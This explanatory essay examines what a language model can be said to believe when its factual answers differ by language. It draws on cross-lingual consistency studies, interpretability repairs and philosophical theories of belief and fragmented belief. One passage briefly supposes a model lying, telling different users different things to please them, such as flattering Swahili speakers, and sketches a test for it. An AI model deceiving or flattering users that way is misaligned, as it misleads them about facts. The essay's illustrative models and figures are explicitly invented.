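# What does a language model believe when its answers differ by language? Fragmented and in-between accounts of belief

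## What is puzzling about a model that contradicts itself across languages?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not always give the same answer to a question in every language. A model may affirm a fact in English and deny it in Swahili. Such a pair is a *language-divergent answer*. A model's *cross-lingual consistency* is the degree to which it gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Philosophers have long puzzled over people whose beliefs seem divided in a similar way. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, mentions a person who would say that a road runs north-south when asked one way and east-west when asked another. It is hard to say what that person believes about the road, and it is hard for much the same reason to say what the model believes.

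A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The basic training task is to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Developers then train the network further on examples of conversation and on human rankings of its replies, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When a user supplies some text, called the *prompt*, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the picking usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce "yes" on one occasion and "no" on another. Researchers therefore often use *repeated sampling*, which means asking the same question many times, each time in a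 fresh conversation, and counting the answers.

### Three models and two lakes

Lake Baikal, in Siberia, is deeper than Lake Tanganyika, in East Africa. Baikal reaches 1,642 metres and Tanganyika 1,470. Suppose someone asks three models whether Baikal is deeper, 20 times in English and 20 times in Swahili. The models and all their figures are invented.

| Invented model | "Yes" in English (of 20) | "Yes" in Swahili (of 20) | "Yes" in total (of 40) |
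|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 21 |

Suppose also that every answer is a plain yes or no, and that swapping the two lakes in the question reverses each answer. Model A's Swahili "no" is then a denial of the claim about Baikal, not the result of a habit of answering no to any question in Swahili.

Real experiments have much the same design. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of four models that took ten samples per fact at each of two randomness settings and used an answer's frequency to estimate its probability. The test found factual answers systematically unstable across languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a related test in which models judge the same claims true or false in several languages.

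Such counts can be summed up in one number, a degree of belief. Philosophers and economists often place the strength of a belief on a scale from 0, certainty that a claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. On the usual reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the number is the most the subject would stake on a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. All three models say yes 21 times in 40, so if the frequency of "yes" measures belief, each has a degree of belief of 0.525.

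That is a fair description of model C but a bad one of A and B. If A's chance of saying yes were 0.525 whatever the language, 19 or more yeses in 20 English answers would turn up about once in 20,000 attempts. The single figure also forecasts A's and B's answers poorly. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, each forecast can be scored by its squared distance from the answer, with lower scores being better. Predicting 0.525 every time gives an average score of 0.249 for each of the three models. Predicting 0.95 for A in English and 0.10 in Swahili lowers the score to 0.069, and swapping the two numbers does the same for B. Separate forecasts for the two languages leave C's score at 0.249, because the language carries almost no information about its answers.

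A also would not behave like a bettor whose degree of belief is 0.53. If its frequencies were betting prices, a bookmaker could sell A the bet on Baikal in English for 0.90, buy it back in Swahili for 0.15, and make a profit of 0.75 however deep the lakes are.

The single number is still a serious proposal. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, lets an observer predict its responses to new prompts. They found that describing highly capable models as holding beliefs is useful, and that this predictability generally rises with capability. A model could be predictable in this way on most claims and still behave like A on this one.

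Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that repeated trials are an unreliable guide to a model's confidence, because settings the user controls, such as the randomness in the choice of tokens, distort the result. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 will say yes every time if the user turns the randomness off, so slight leans in opposite directions in two languages could look like model A's sharp split. The invented counts are therefore best taken as tendencies at one common, ordinary setting. They show that A answers differently in the two languages, but not that it is 95 per cent confident of anything.

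### Ordinary belief reports

Ordinary words describe model A little better than the number does. If we say that A believes the claim about Baikal, anyone who relies on that description will expect a yes in Swahili and get a no 18 times in 20. If we say that A disbelieves the claim, the description will be wrong in English 19 times in 20. The word "unsure" fits C but not A, because unsure speakers waver and A hardly wavers in either language.

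"A believes both that Baikal is deeper and that it is not" is compatible with both sets of A's answers, but also with other patterns of answers. It describes B equally well, which gives Swahili speakers the right answer and English speakers the wrong one, and it is compatible with a model that gives both answers in English. To be useful, the report must add which answer A gives in which language. Schwitzgebel makes this objection using the example of a man who sincerely asserts that men and women are intellectually equal, yet is surprised when a woman says something intelligent at a meeting. To make sense of the statement that he believes both things, we must specify where he acts like an egalitarian and where he acts like a sexist. Schwitzgebel argues that once we have done so, attributing two contradictory beliefs to him adds nothing. A defender of contradictory beliefs could reply that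 they would explain the pattern rather than merely label it, which would be a real advantage if there were independent evidence of two beliefs.

"A believes it in English" is closer to the facts, and is probably what most people would say if pressed, but it is an odd belief report. Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude to a *proposition*, the thing that a sentence expresses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" as two sentences that express the same one. On that view, if the English and the Swahili mean the same, the language is part of the question and not part of what A believes. The report also covers only the 40 trials. We can't tell from it what A would answer in French, or whether A would allow for Baikal's greater depth if a Swahili speaker asked how much cable to pack for each lake.

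### Two theories of belief

How one interprets model A depends a great deal on what one thinks a belief is. *Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to have the pattern of dispositions typical of believing it, where a *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. In Schwitzgebel's example, you believe that there is beer in the fridge if you tend to go there when you want a beer, say yes when someone asks whether there is any, show surprise on finding none, and so forth. On this view, it doesn't matter what internal mechanism produces the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Some of the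 dispositions typical of belief concern feelings, such as surprise. A philosopher who wants to set consciousness aside can speak of *belief\**, which requires only the behavioural and inferential dispositions.

A subject can fit such a pattern more or less well, as people can be more or less extraverted, and model A plainly fits it in part. Dispositionalists can discount the Swahili answers, though, because a tendency to assent to a claim counts only in suitable circumstances, such as when the subject understands the language. If A's Swahili were poor, its denials might show nothing about what it believes about the lakes. Poor Swahili would more likely produce guesses than 18 denials in 20, but a model that took the word for "deeper" to mean "shallower" would produce that result.

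*Representationalism* is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. On this view, you believe there is beer in the fridge because your mind contains a representation with that content, which you can retrieve and use in reasoning when you are thirsty or when someone asks. Philosophers sometimes loosely call the store of such representations a "belief box". Representationalists tend to treat belief as a yes-or-no matter, since it is unclear how a mind could half-store something. If you sometimes fail to retrieve the representation, you still have the belief, and the failure is a lapse in performance. A mind can also contain representations of both a claim and its denial.

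For a representationalist, then, the 40 answers leave the main issue open, because different states inside the network could produce the same counts. Model A might contain a single representation of Baikal as the deeper lake that Swahili questions do not activate, with the Swahili answers coming from some cruder association. Or it might contain two conflicting representations. Dispositionalists would also want more evidence, but they would want it from more languages and from tasks in which the depth of the lakes matters though nobody asks about it.

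### Quasi-belief

Many readers will object that a language model does not believe anything, in any language. The philosopher David Chalmers postpones that dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by attributing *quasi-beliefs* to the systems that people converse with. A system quasi-believes a claim if an observer can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, offer roughly this as a theory of belief. Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of a new word, so philosophers who think that real belief requires more can also use it.

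Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises a different objection. A user can tell a model to play a villain, and its quasi-beliefs change at once. Congdon doubts that a state which one prompt can reverse is a psychological state at all, rather than a prediction fitted to the context. Changing the language is enough to reverse Model A's answer, which seems to support this objection. But nobody takes the villain's lines for the model's own view, because the user asked it to pretend. The Swahili speaker asks a sincere question and wants the truth, so pretence can't explain the false answer, which is also consistent enough to predict.

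Chalmers replies to worries about erratic behaviour that a core of consistency is enough for an observer to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to a model, though in some areas the model may be too inconsistent to have any. This doesn't clearly settle the case of A, whose answers are consistent within English and within Swahili but hard to interpret simply when taken together. Even so, quasi-belief is the right neutral term to start from. From here on, "belief" will mean quasi-belief when applied to a model, except in discussions of theories of belief in the full sense.

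### Do unstable answers rule out belief?

A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a language model's behaviour a great deal, an observation that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) credit to Murray Shanahan and others. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they regard this instability as "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires because together they make sense of what an agent does in pursuit of its goals. If a model's behaviour shifts with every rewording, it is hard to see any goal it is pursuing. Representationalists face a similar problem, since a representation that does not steadily guide behaviour across prompts may not play the causal role that belief requires.

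Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies. One is to count each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, the instance that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win, even if Monday's instance only wanted to write a poem. Applied to model A, this turns a self-contradiction into a disagreement among 40 short-lived agents. The reply has some support from Chalmers, who also ties the thing we talk to to the thread of a conversation. But it doesn't explain why the agents divide by language, with 19 of the 20 English ones giving one answer and 18 of the 20 Swahili ones giving the other. The reason for that must lie in the model they share. The reply also wouldn't remove the contradiction if A gave both answers in one bilingual conversation.

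The other reply is that the model is more stable than its answers suggest. It might have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Its varying answers would then be evidence that it is lying, not that it lacks a belief. Model A, for example, might be flattering Swahili speakers about Lake Tanganyika, since many of them live near it. We could test this by having a user write in English and mention living in Tanzania. If A is responding to who is asking, it should change its answer for this user too. It is much harder to think of a motive for model B, which misinforms English speakers and tells Swahili speakers the truth.

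Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open. They think representationalists have the easier task in the long run, because researchers can inspect the inside of a language model far more thoroughly than a human brain. Their worry seems to apply less to A than to a model whose answers change with small changes in punctuation. An interpreter who knows the language of the question can predict A's answers very well, but has no way to say what A believes except by repeating the table.

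The difficulty extends to knowledge. Most philosophers treat knowledge as true belief with good grounds, so if it is doubtful whether A believes the claim, it is also doubtful whether A knows it. Researchers often write as if the question of what models know were settled. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained mainly on English as encoding a great deal of world knowledge that they often fail to express in other languages. That is a natural description of model A, but applying it to model B would mean holding that B knows which lake is deeper and cannot express this in English.

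We therefore need to ask which account of a divided mind best fits the evidence about answers that differ by language, and when we can say that a model which gives such answers knows the fact in question.

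## How often do the answers diverge, and where in the model does the difference arise?

### Two measures of disagreement

Researchers measure cross-lingual consistency in several ways, and a model that looks steady on one measure can look erratic on another. *Fair Fact-Checking* uses *directional consistency*, which starts from the claims that a model judges correctly in English and gives the share that it also judges correctly in a second language:

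directional consistency = 1 − P(other language wrong | English right)

The vertical bar means "given that". If a model judges 800 claims correctly in English and gets 120 of them wrong in Turkish, its directional consistency for Turkish is 1 − 120/800, or 0.85.

The measure deliberately includes only claims the model gets right in English, because a simple count of agreements would give credit for the same wrong answer in two languages. It therefore misses cases where the model is wrong in English but right in another language. Model B, which is wrong about Lake Baikal in English and right in Swahili, could do the same on a hundred claims without lowering its score. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that guesses at random in Turkish still scores about 0.5 if half the claims are true.

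The *Jensen-Shannon distance* compares all the answers a model gives in two languages, right or wrong. Let P be the distribution of its answers in English (how often it gives each one) and Q the distribution in Swahili. Average the two to get M = (P + Q)/2. Then find how far P lies from M, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/M(x)]

The sum runs over every answer x. The distance is the square root of the mean of this sum and the corresponding sum for Q. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

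Model A says yes with a frequency of 0.95 in English and 0.10 in Swahili, so M gives "yes" 0.525 and "no" 0.475. Then:

KL(P‖M) = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.525) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.475) ≈ 0.650

KL(Q‖M) = 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.525) + 0.90 log₂(0.90/0.475) ≈ 0.591

The mean is about 0.62, and its square root, the distance, is about 0.79. Model C, with frequencies of 0.55 and 0.50, has the same M, but both its divergences are roughly 0.0018 and its distance is 0.04. The distance therefore easily separates A from C, which have the same single figure of 0.525. It doesn't separate A from B, whose distance is also 0.79, because it doesn't depend on which answer is true.

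Small samples inflate the distance. Two sets of ten tosses of the same fair coin differ by about 0.15 on average, so a distance of that size between two sets of ten answers may be due to chance.

### How often the answers differ

*Fair Fact-Checking* tested eight openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims in eight languages. Half of the claims were true. Each prompt asked for TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers compared the model's scores for the two words. When a model judged a claim correctly in English, it misjudged the same claim in another language 15.7 per cent of the time on average (a mean directional consistency of 0.843). This error rate ranged from 9.7 per cent for Qwen-32B to 28.5 per cent for Mistral-7B.

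These figures come from a narrow set of facts. More than a third of the claims are about which places are twin cities, and nearly three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The translations also come from templates that don't always produce grammatical sentences. The Polish versions, for example, leave nouns in their dictionary form where Polish requires a different ending. Some of the lost verdicts may therefore be due to awkward sentences or obscure twinning arrangements.

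Results are worse on PolyFact, a much larger dataset that von Rad and colleagues built from the public database Wikidata. It contains 58,807 facts, each with a four-option question in twelve languages. They tested two models of about 7 billion parameters on 2,039 of the facts. OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English text, chose the right option 46.7 per cent of the time in nine widely used languages and 37.5 per cent of the time in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It was right in all twelve languages on only 1.7 per cent of the facts. Qwen-2.5, which was trained on more multilingual text, was right in all twelve on 5.3 per cent.

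Such low figures partly reflect how strict the measure is. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) points out that a mixed result is more likely with more languages and with accuracies close to 50 per cent. If OLMo-2's successes in different languages were independent, it would be right in all twelve on about 0.006 per cent of facts, given its accuracy in each. The actual rate is about 300 times higher. Part of the excess must come from facts that are easy in every language, but the twelve languages do not work like twelve unconnected models.

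Both of these tests give the model a set of answers to choose from. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* instead had four models complete a sentence freely in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Averaged over facts, the Jensen-Shannon distance between two languages ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. The distance also varied by kind of fact, with a mean of 0.125 for capitals, 0.363 for religions, 0.397 for cities of origin and 0.405 for occupations.

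The distances for occupations and origins are larger than the sampling noise of a coin toss could explain, though noise does grow with the number of plausible answers. Many of these differences need not be contradictions. For example, the dataset lists France as a correct answer for the citizenship of the Soviet-born chess champion Boris Spassky, so a model that says "France" in Spanish and "Russia" in English has not contradicted itself. Capitals usually have one right answer, and their mean distance is about what could result from chance in a model that wavers between answers, or from a minority of complete reversals in a model that is otherwise steady, but the mean alone can't distinguish these cases.

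These rates may not hold for the strongest current systems. *Knowledge Localization* reports that inconsistency has persisted as models have grown, but has shifted to rarer facts and new tasks. Models also differ widely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered yes-or-no questions about Swiss referendums the same way in all four national languages 97.9 per cent of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50 per cent of the time. These questions, however, concern values more than facts.

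### Do the models contradict themselves or waver?

A wrong answer in a second language could come from a model like A, which is steadily wrong there, or from one like C, which has no settled answer. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that wavering accounts for most of the gap. One of their examples is the question of when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, which comes from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly and confidently answers 1992 in Hindi but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. Its answers in other languages scatter around the right year, whereas guesses from a model that could not access the fact in those languages should have no tendency to centre on 1992.

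Suppose the model scores every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities, so that multiplying all the scores by a positive number less than one flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The researchers call an error *unbiased* if the second language only shrinks the scores in this way, and *biased* if it makes a different answer the most likely. For a yes-or-no question, a probability of 0.95 for "yes" means odds of 19 to 1. Halving the scores takes the square root of the odds, which gives about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.81. The model now makes many more mistakes, but "yes" is still its most likely answer, and a majority vote among nine such answers would be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

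Taking a majority vote in each language therefore distinguishes the two kinds of error, because voting makes the languages agree more often if they favour the same answer and less often if they favour different ones. Model A's single answers in English and Swahili agree 14 per cent of the time, and its majority verdicts would almost never agree. Flattening can't turn its 0.95 in English into 0.10 in Swahili, since a flattened 0.95 never falls below 0.5, so A's error is biased in this sense.

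Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One set of questions came from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and the other consisted of multiple-choice exam questions that mix languages within one question. The difference between languages shrank as they pooled more answers, and they estimate that the error was unbiased for about 90 per cent of the Wikipedia questions and 95 per cent of the exam questions. When a model was confident in the original language, its answers agreed almost completely across languages, as flattening predicts.

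If these estimates hold generally, models like A are rare, and most answers that differ by language resemble a yes and a no from a model that leans slightly the same way in both languages. But I would not generalise them that far, and two features of the design are reasons for caution.

The Wikipedia questions concern facts that only one language edition records, so they largely exclude cases in which two languages have conflicting versions of a fact. The comparison also pools the answers from all eleven other languages, so averaging could hide a consistent error in one of them. The researchers limit their conclusion to languages with plenty of training text.

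The work shows that a single answer can mislead. With the randomness turned off, Gemini dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time. At the ordinary setting, its answers averaged 1991.7. Anyone who relied on the first result would have concluded that the model held a firm false belief, when its answers at the ordinary setting were only scattered around the correct date.

### How many of the divergent answers are denials?

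Much of what researchers count as inconsistency involves no denial, so it is not a language-divergent answer. Von Rad and colleagues found that the most common failure in the untrained OLMo-2's open-ended answers, in every language, was incoherent output, such as random numbers, the word "what", or a mixture of languages. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, the model often gave the right answer in English, writing "London" where the Spanish question called for "Londres". The scoring counts this as an error, although both names refer to the same city. In languages with other scripts, the model more often named the wrong thing in the right language. Such an answer is at most an implied denial, because the question did not mention the right answer.

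The TRUE-or-FALSE verdicts in *Fair Fact-Checking* come closest to real denials. A lost verdict means that the model judged a claim correctly in English and incorrectly in another language. Several models lean heavily towards TRUE or FALSE in some languages, whatever the claim, so the paper sets the cutoff between the two verdicts at the middle of each language's range of scores. The 15.7 per cent counts these adjusted verdicts rather than the answers the models would have given. For example, a claim can count as rejected in Arabic because it scored below the typical Arabic claim, even if the model would have answered TRUE. The paper also takes only one reading per claim, which doesn't distinguish a firm rejection from a slight lean towards FALSE.

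The correction is reasonable because a model can say yes without agreeing with the claim. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tested eight models in six languages on moral and social judgments, with questions worded both ways and in negative form. It warns that counting yeses can measure how a model tends to answer rather than what it judges. Swapping the two lakes in the invented experiment guards against the same mistake.

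Tests that use only true statements may miss part of the problem. *SWORD* (2026) presents models with statements from Wikidata and with distorted versions that they should reject. For most models, the facts they got right in the original statements varied little between groups of languages. The differences were larger for the distorted statements. Outside English, especially in Korean and Japanese, the statements Llama 3.1 judged correctly overlapped little with those other models got right.

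The best available estimate is therefore that models of this size reverse their verdict on roughly 10% to 25% of the claims they judge correctly in English. They probably reverse far fewer consistently, as A does. Counting those cases would require testing each claim, phrased both ways, many times in each language.

### Three steps of factual recall

To answer "What is the capital of France?" in Japanese, a model has to connect the Japanese name with France, find the capital, and produce "Paris" in Japanese. Researchers can look for the fault in each of these steps. The model processes a prompt in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*, and turns it into a new list. Using a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the model's final output step to an earlier layer and see which words would rank highest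 if processing stopped there.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, studied name recognition by asking 12 models to recall 2,619 facts in 17 languages and to translate the two names in each fact. When a model could translate neither name in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. In every model, language pairs with more successful translation of the subject's name also tended to have more consistent answers, with a correlation above 0.7.

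Changing the prompts gives better evidence of cause. When the researchers added the English name in brackets after the Japanese one, the accuracy of OLMo-2 13B rose from 0.43 to 0.56. Its consistency, which is the share of facts it got right in both languages out of those it got right in at least one, rose from 0.39 to 0.55. The added name doesn't reveal the capital, so the model must already have had the information it used. Piratla and colleagues report a similar result for Gemini 2.0 models, where borrowing names from the original language closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap.

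Recognising the name is not enough to recall the fact, though. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one name in over 99 per cent of cases, yet it recalled the fact in both languages in only 64 per cent. Its accuracy of 0.73 implies that it was right in exactly one language in about 18 per cent of cases and wrong in both in another 18 per cent. Adding the English name raised its accuracy only to 0.76. For a model like this, most errors must come from failures to find the attribute or produce the answer, or from subtler failures of recognition that a translation test doesn't detect.

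*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) compares a model's leading predictions at every layer for two versions of a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". One version is entirely in English, and the other replaces only the name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. In several models, the middle layers narrowed the gap in consistency between languages that resemble English and those that do not, and later layers widened it again. The larger Llama model recovered its consistency from the middle layers onwards but hit a bottleneck at the last layer. Larger models were generally only slightly more consistent than smaller ones.

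Translating the answer out of English can't fully explain the late drop, because both versions of the sentence call for an English word. The choice of name must still affect the late layers in some other way. To test this, Ai and colleagues copied activations from the all-English sentence into the mixed one. Consistency improved in the larger models of two families, but in the Llama family only the smaller model improved, so the result is at best suggestive evidence of a cause.

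Producing the answer in the right language is a separate source of error. In the Spanish example from von Rad and colleagues, "London" ranks high in the later layers of OLMo-2 while "Londres" remains far down the list, so the model retrieves the city but fails to name it in Spanish. This failure can't explain the lost verdicts in the fact-checking test, because the answer words there were TRUE and FALSE in every language.

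### What repairs recover

If a small intervention restores the right answer without supplying it, the model must have had the relevant information. *Fair Fact-Checking* introduces a method, RoSh, based on this reasoning. The researchers first trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to separate true claims from false ones using only the models' activations. They scored the probe and the models' own verdicts by how often each ranks a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside English, the probe scored 0.910 and the models' verdicts 0.823. In English, the figures were 0.935 and 0.870.

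The models' verdicts were 0.046 better in English than in other languages. The probe's scores differed by 0.026, which the researchers attribute to a weaker representation of the facts outside English. The remaining 0.021 (the figures are rounded) arises because the output step makes poorer use, outside English, of information that the probe can find.

Their toy example shows how this can happen. Each activation has three numbers, and the output step uses only the first. In English, two true claims are at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and two false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0), so the second number separates them and the first is no help. RoSh subtracts the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0), rotates the result by 90 degrees and adds the English average, (0,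 0, 0). The true claim at (4, 7, 0) moves first to (−1, 2, 0) and then to (2, 1, 0), the position of its English counterpart.

In a real model the researchers calculate the rotation from 750 claims in both languages, apply it at up to three layers, and test it on 750 other claims. A selection of the results shows what it achieves:

| Model | Score outside English, before and after | Correct English verdicts lost, before and after |
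|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.740 → 0.829 | 25.0% → 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 → 0.809 | 28.5% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.879 → 0.889 | 9.7% → 8.9% |
| Llama-70B | 0.865 → 0.883 | 10.5% → 8.5% |
| Mean of all eight | 0.823 → 0.859 | 15.7% → 12.3% |

A rotation can be undone, so it neither adds nor removes information about a particular claim. Performance collapsed when each claim was matched with the wrong English partner before the rotation was calculated, which rules out that any disturbance would help. The result is good evidence that some facts were present in the model but unused.

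RoSh closes 75 per cent of the average gap in scores but reduces the number of correct English verdicts that are reversed in another language by only about a fifth. The gap can shrink more than the reversals do because claims the model gets right only in the other language offset those it gets right only in English. Qwen-32B ends up slightly more accurate outside English than in it, but still reverses almost 9 per cent of its correct English verdicts. A model can therefore have the same average score in two languages and still give different answers about the same claims.

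Further training is another way to make answers more consistent, and von Rad and colleagues compared four methods. Ordinary supervised training on the right answers improved multiple-choice accuracy but left OLMo-2's consistency across languages roughly unchanged. DCO, which pushes a model's answer probabilities in different languages towards each other, raised the share of facts that Qwen-2.5 got right in all twelve languages from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent, but did not improve answers to open-ended questions. On those questions, CM-Align, which uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages, worked best for OLMo-2. The best method for Qwen-2.5 was a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer and added a bonus when the answers in all twelve languages were right.

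That reinforcement learning also improved OLMo-2's accuracy on open-ended questions in languages it did not include, by 12.6 percentage points in Catalan and 11.5 in Dutch. Training on other facts in other languages can hardly have taught the model these facts in Catalan, so it must have had many of them already. However, much of the improvement came from replacing incoherent output with proper answers, which shows that the model had been unable to express the facts, not that it had denied them.

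*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* tests interventions meant to make Gemma 3 12B answer an English question as it would answer the same question in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One adds a fixed pattern to the activations, and another trains a small add-on to the network. The simplest tells the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the relevant country. On one set of disputed facts, this instruction reduced the distance between the English and German answers from 0.524 to 0.396, and between the English and Bulgarian answers from 0.583 to 0.490. It did about as well as the more invasive methods and disturbed answers about ordinary facts less than the added pattern did.

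The study concludes that inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selection, because the model can give the other answer in English but does not do so by default. The remaining distances are large, so the instruction recovers only part of the difference. The instruction also prompts the model to guess what a typical Bulgarian would say, which may not be the same as retrieving whatever produces its own answers in Bulgarian. Skill at such guessing would explain well why the instruction raised the share of local answers from 33 to 86 per cent on 50 multiple-choice questions per country about customs such as dinner times, while the other two methods barely changed it.

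### Three possible causes

A model's answers could differ between languages because it lacks the fact in one language, because it has a shared record of the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked in one of the languages, or because it has stored different information from texts in different languages.

Models with little training text outside English, such as OLMo-2, are the most likely to have missing facts, which may explain part of the weaker representation that the RoSh probe found. But a model can sometimes answer correctly in a language whose texts do not contain the fact. For questions drawn from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, GPT-5 was correct in both that language and another about half the time. Piratla and colleagues found that Gemini answers a question about the Indian hill of Pavagadh correctly in almost every language they tried, even though the name appears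 on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Technical faults can also cause apparent gaps. In the first RoSh tests of DeepSeek-67B, the software that splits text into tokens was discarding all Chinese characters, and the model seemed to be guessing. Fixing this raised its Chinese score from 0.501 to 0.855.

There is much stronger evidence that the model shares facts across languages but fails to retrieve them for some questions. This evidence includes the answers restored by using an English name, the verdicts restored by a rotation, and cases like "London" and "Londres". Most of the wavering answers probably also reflect shared facts, since they centre on the same answer as in the original language. It remains unclear why the model would recall a fact less reliably in a second language.

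A model may store different answers in different languages because the texts it learned from conflict. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers write and update the language editions of Wikipedia independently, so the editions come to contradict each other, and models learn from all of them. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models handle such conflicts. When only one of two documents contained the fact, the models generally used it, whatever the language of the question, but when the documents disagreed, the models strongly favored the one in the question's language. These documents were supplied with the question, however, and models may treat what they learned in training differently.

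If a model stored conflicting content in different languages, the methods described so far would have trouble detecting it. Where a model had stored a falsehood in Arabic, a probe trained to find the truth would record an error, which would look like noise. Piratla and colleagues could not rule out a steady difference between languages on 5 to 10 per cent of questions. These may be cases of conflicting content, but the researchers suspect that some of the questions are faulty. Experiments that change a fact in one language and test it in others offer a more direct check, because the experimenters know which fact they changed.

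## Can one mind have different information available in different languages?

A person can hold conflicting information for years without noticing, as long as they never have to use all of it at once. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so at least one of the three beliefs had to be false.

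Lewis's explanation is that his beliefs came in overlapping *fragments* (also called compartments). A fragment is a body of information that guides only some of a subject's behaviour. One of Lewis's fragments included the belief that the street ran east-west, another included the belief that the railway ran north-south, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put them together, he concluded instead that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest.

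### A logic for divided beliefs

In standard logic, a contradiction implies every claim. Take a claim P and its denial, not-P, and let Q be any other claim, such as that the moon is made of cheese. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true. But not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. Lewis had contradictory beliefs about Princeton and did not believe everything, so something must have blocked this inference. The logicians he was answering wanted to block it by weakening the rules of inference. Lewis kept the rules but required all the premises to come from the same fragment.

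On his definition, a claim is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. P can then be true according to one fragment and not-P according to another, while "P and not-P" is true according to none. Inferring a conjunction from two separate claims is therefore no longer valid, but inferences from a single premise remain valid because they can't combine claims from different fragments.

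Let P be the claim that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika. The invented model A affirms P in English and denies it in Swahili. Suppose it has an English fragment that contains P and a Swahili fragment that contains not-P. Both fragments might also contain the claim that Baikal is in Siberia. In English, A could infer that a cable long enough to reach the bottom of Baikal would also reach the bottom of Tanganyika, while in Swahili it could infer that a cable long enough for Tanganyika would also reach the bottom of Baikal. It could not infer in either language that the moon is made of cheese, because neither fragment contains both P and not-P.

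Lewis also mentions a stricter definition, on which A believes a claim only if it is true according to every fragment. By that standard, A has no belief about which lake is deeper, though it has one about where Baikal is. Lewis thinks both definitions are legitimate. Choosing between them changes what we call A's beliefs but not what we predict it will answer.

His examples of inconsistent bodies of information include encyclopedias and data banks, and he suggests that people and a question-answering computer might well keep inconsistent information apart in similar ways. He leaves open whether the separation comes from how the information is stored or how it is used, so his account does not require separate stores inside the model.

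### Several belief states in one mind

Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in 1984 from a different theory. He treats a *belief state* as a set of possible worlds, the complete ways things could be that the subject has not ruled out. The subject believes a claim if it is true in all of those worlds. This has the awkward consequence that anyone who believes a claim also believes everything it entails, however hard that is to work out. Stalnaker's solution was to allow one person several belief states, so that someone could believe one premise in one state and a second premise in another, and never draw the conclusion.

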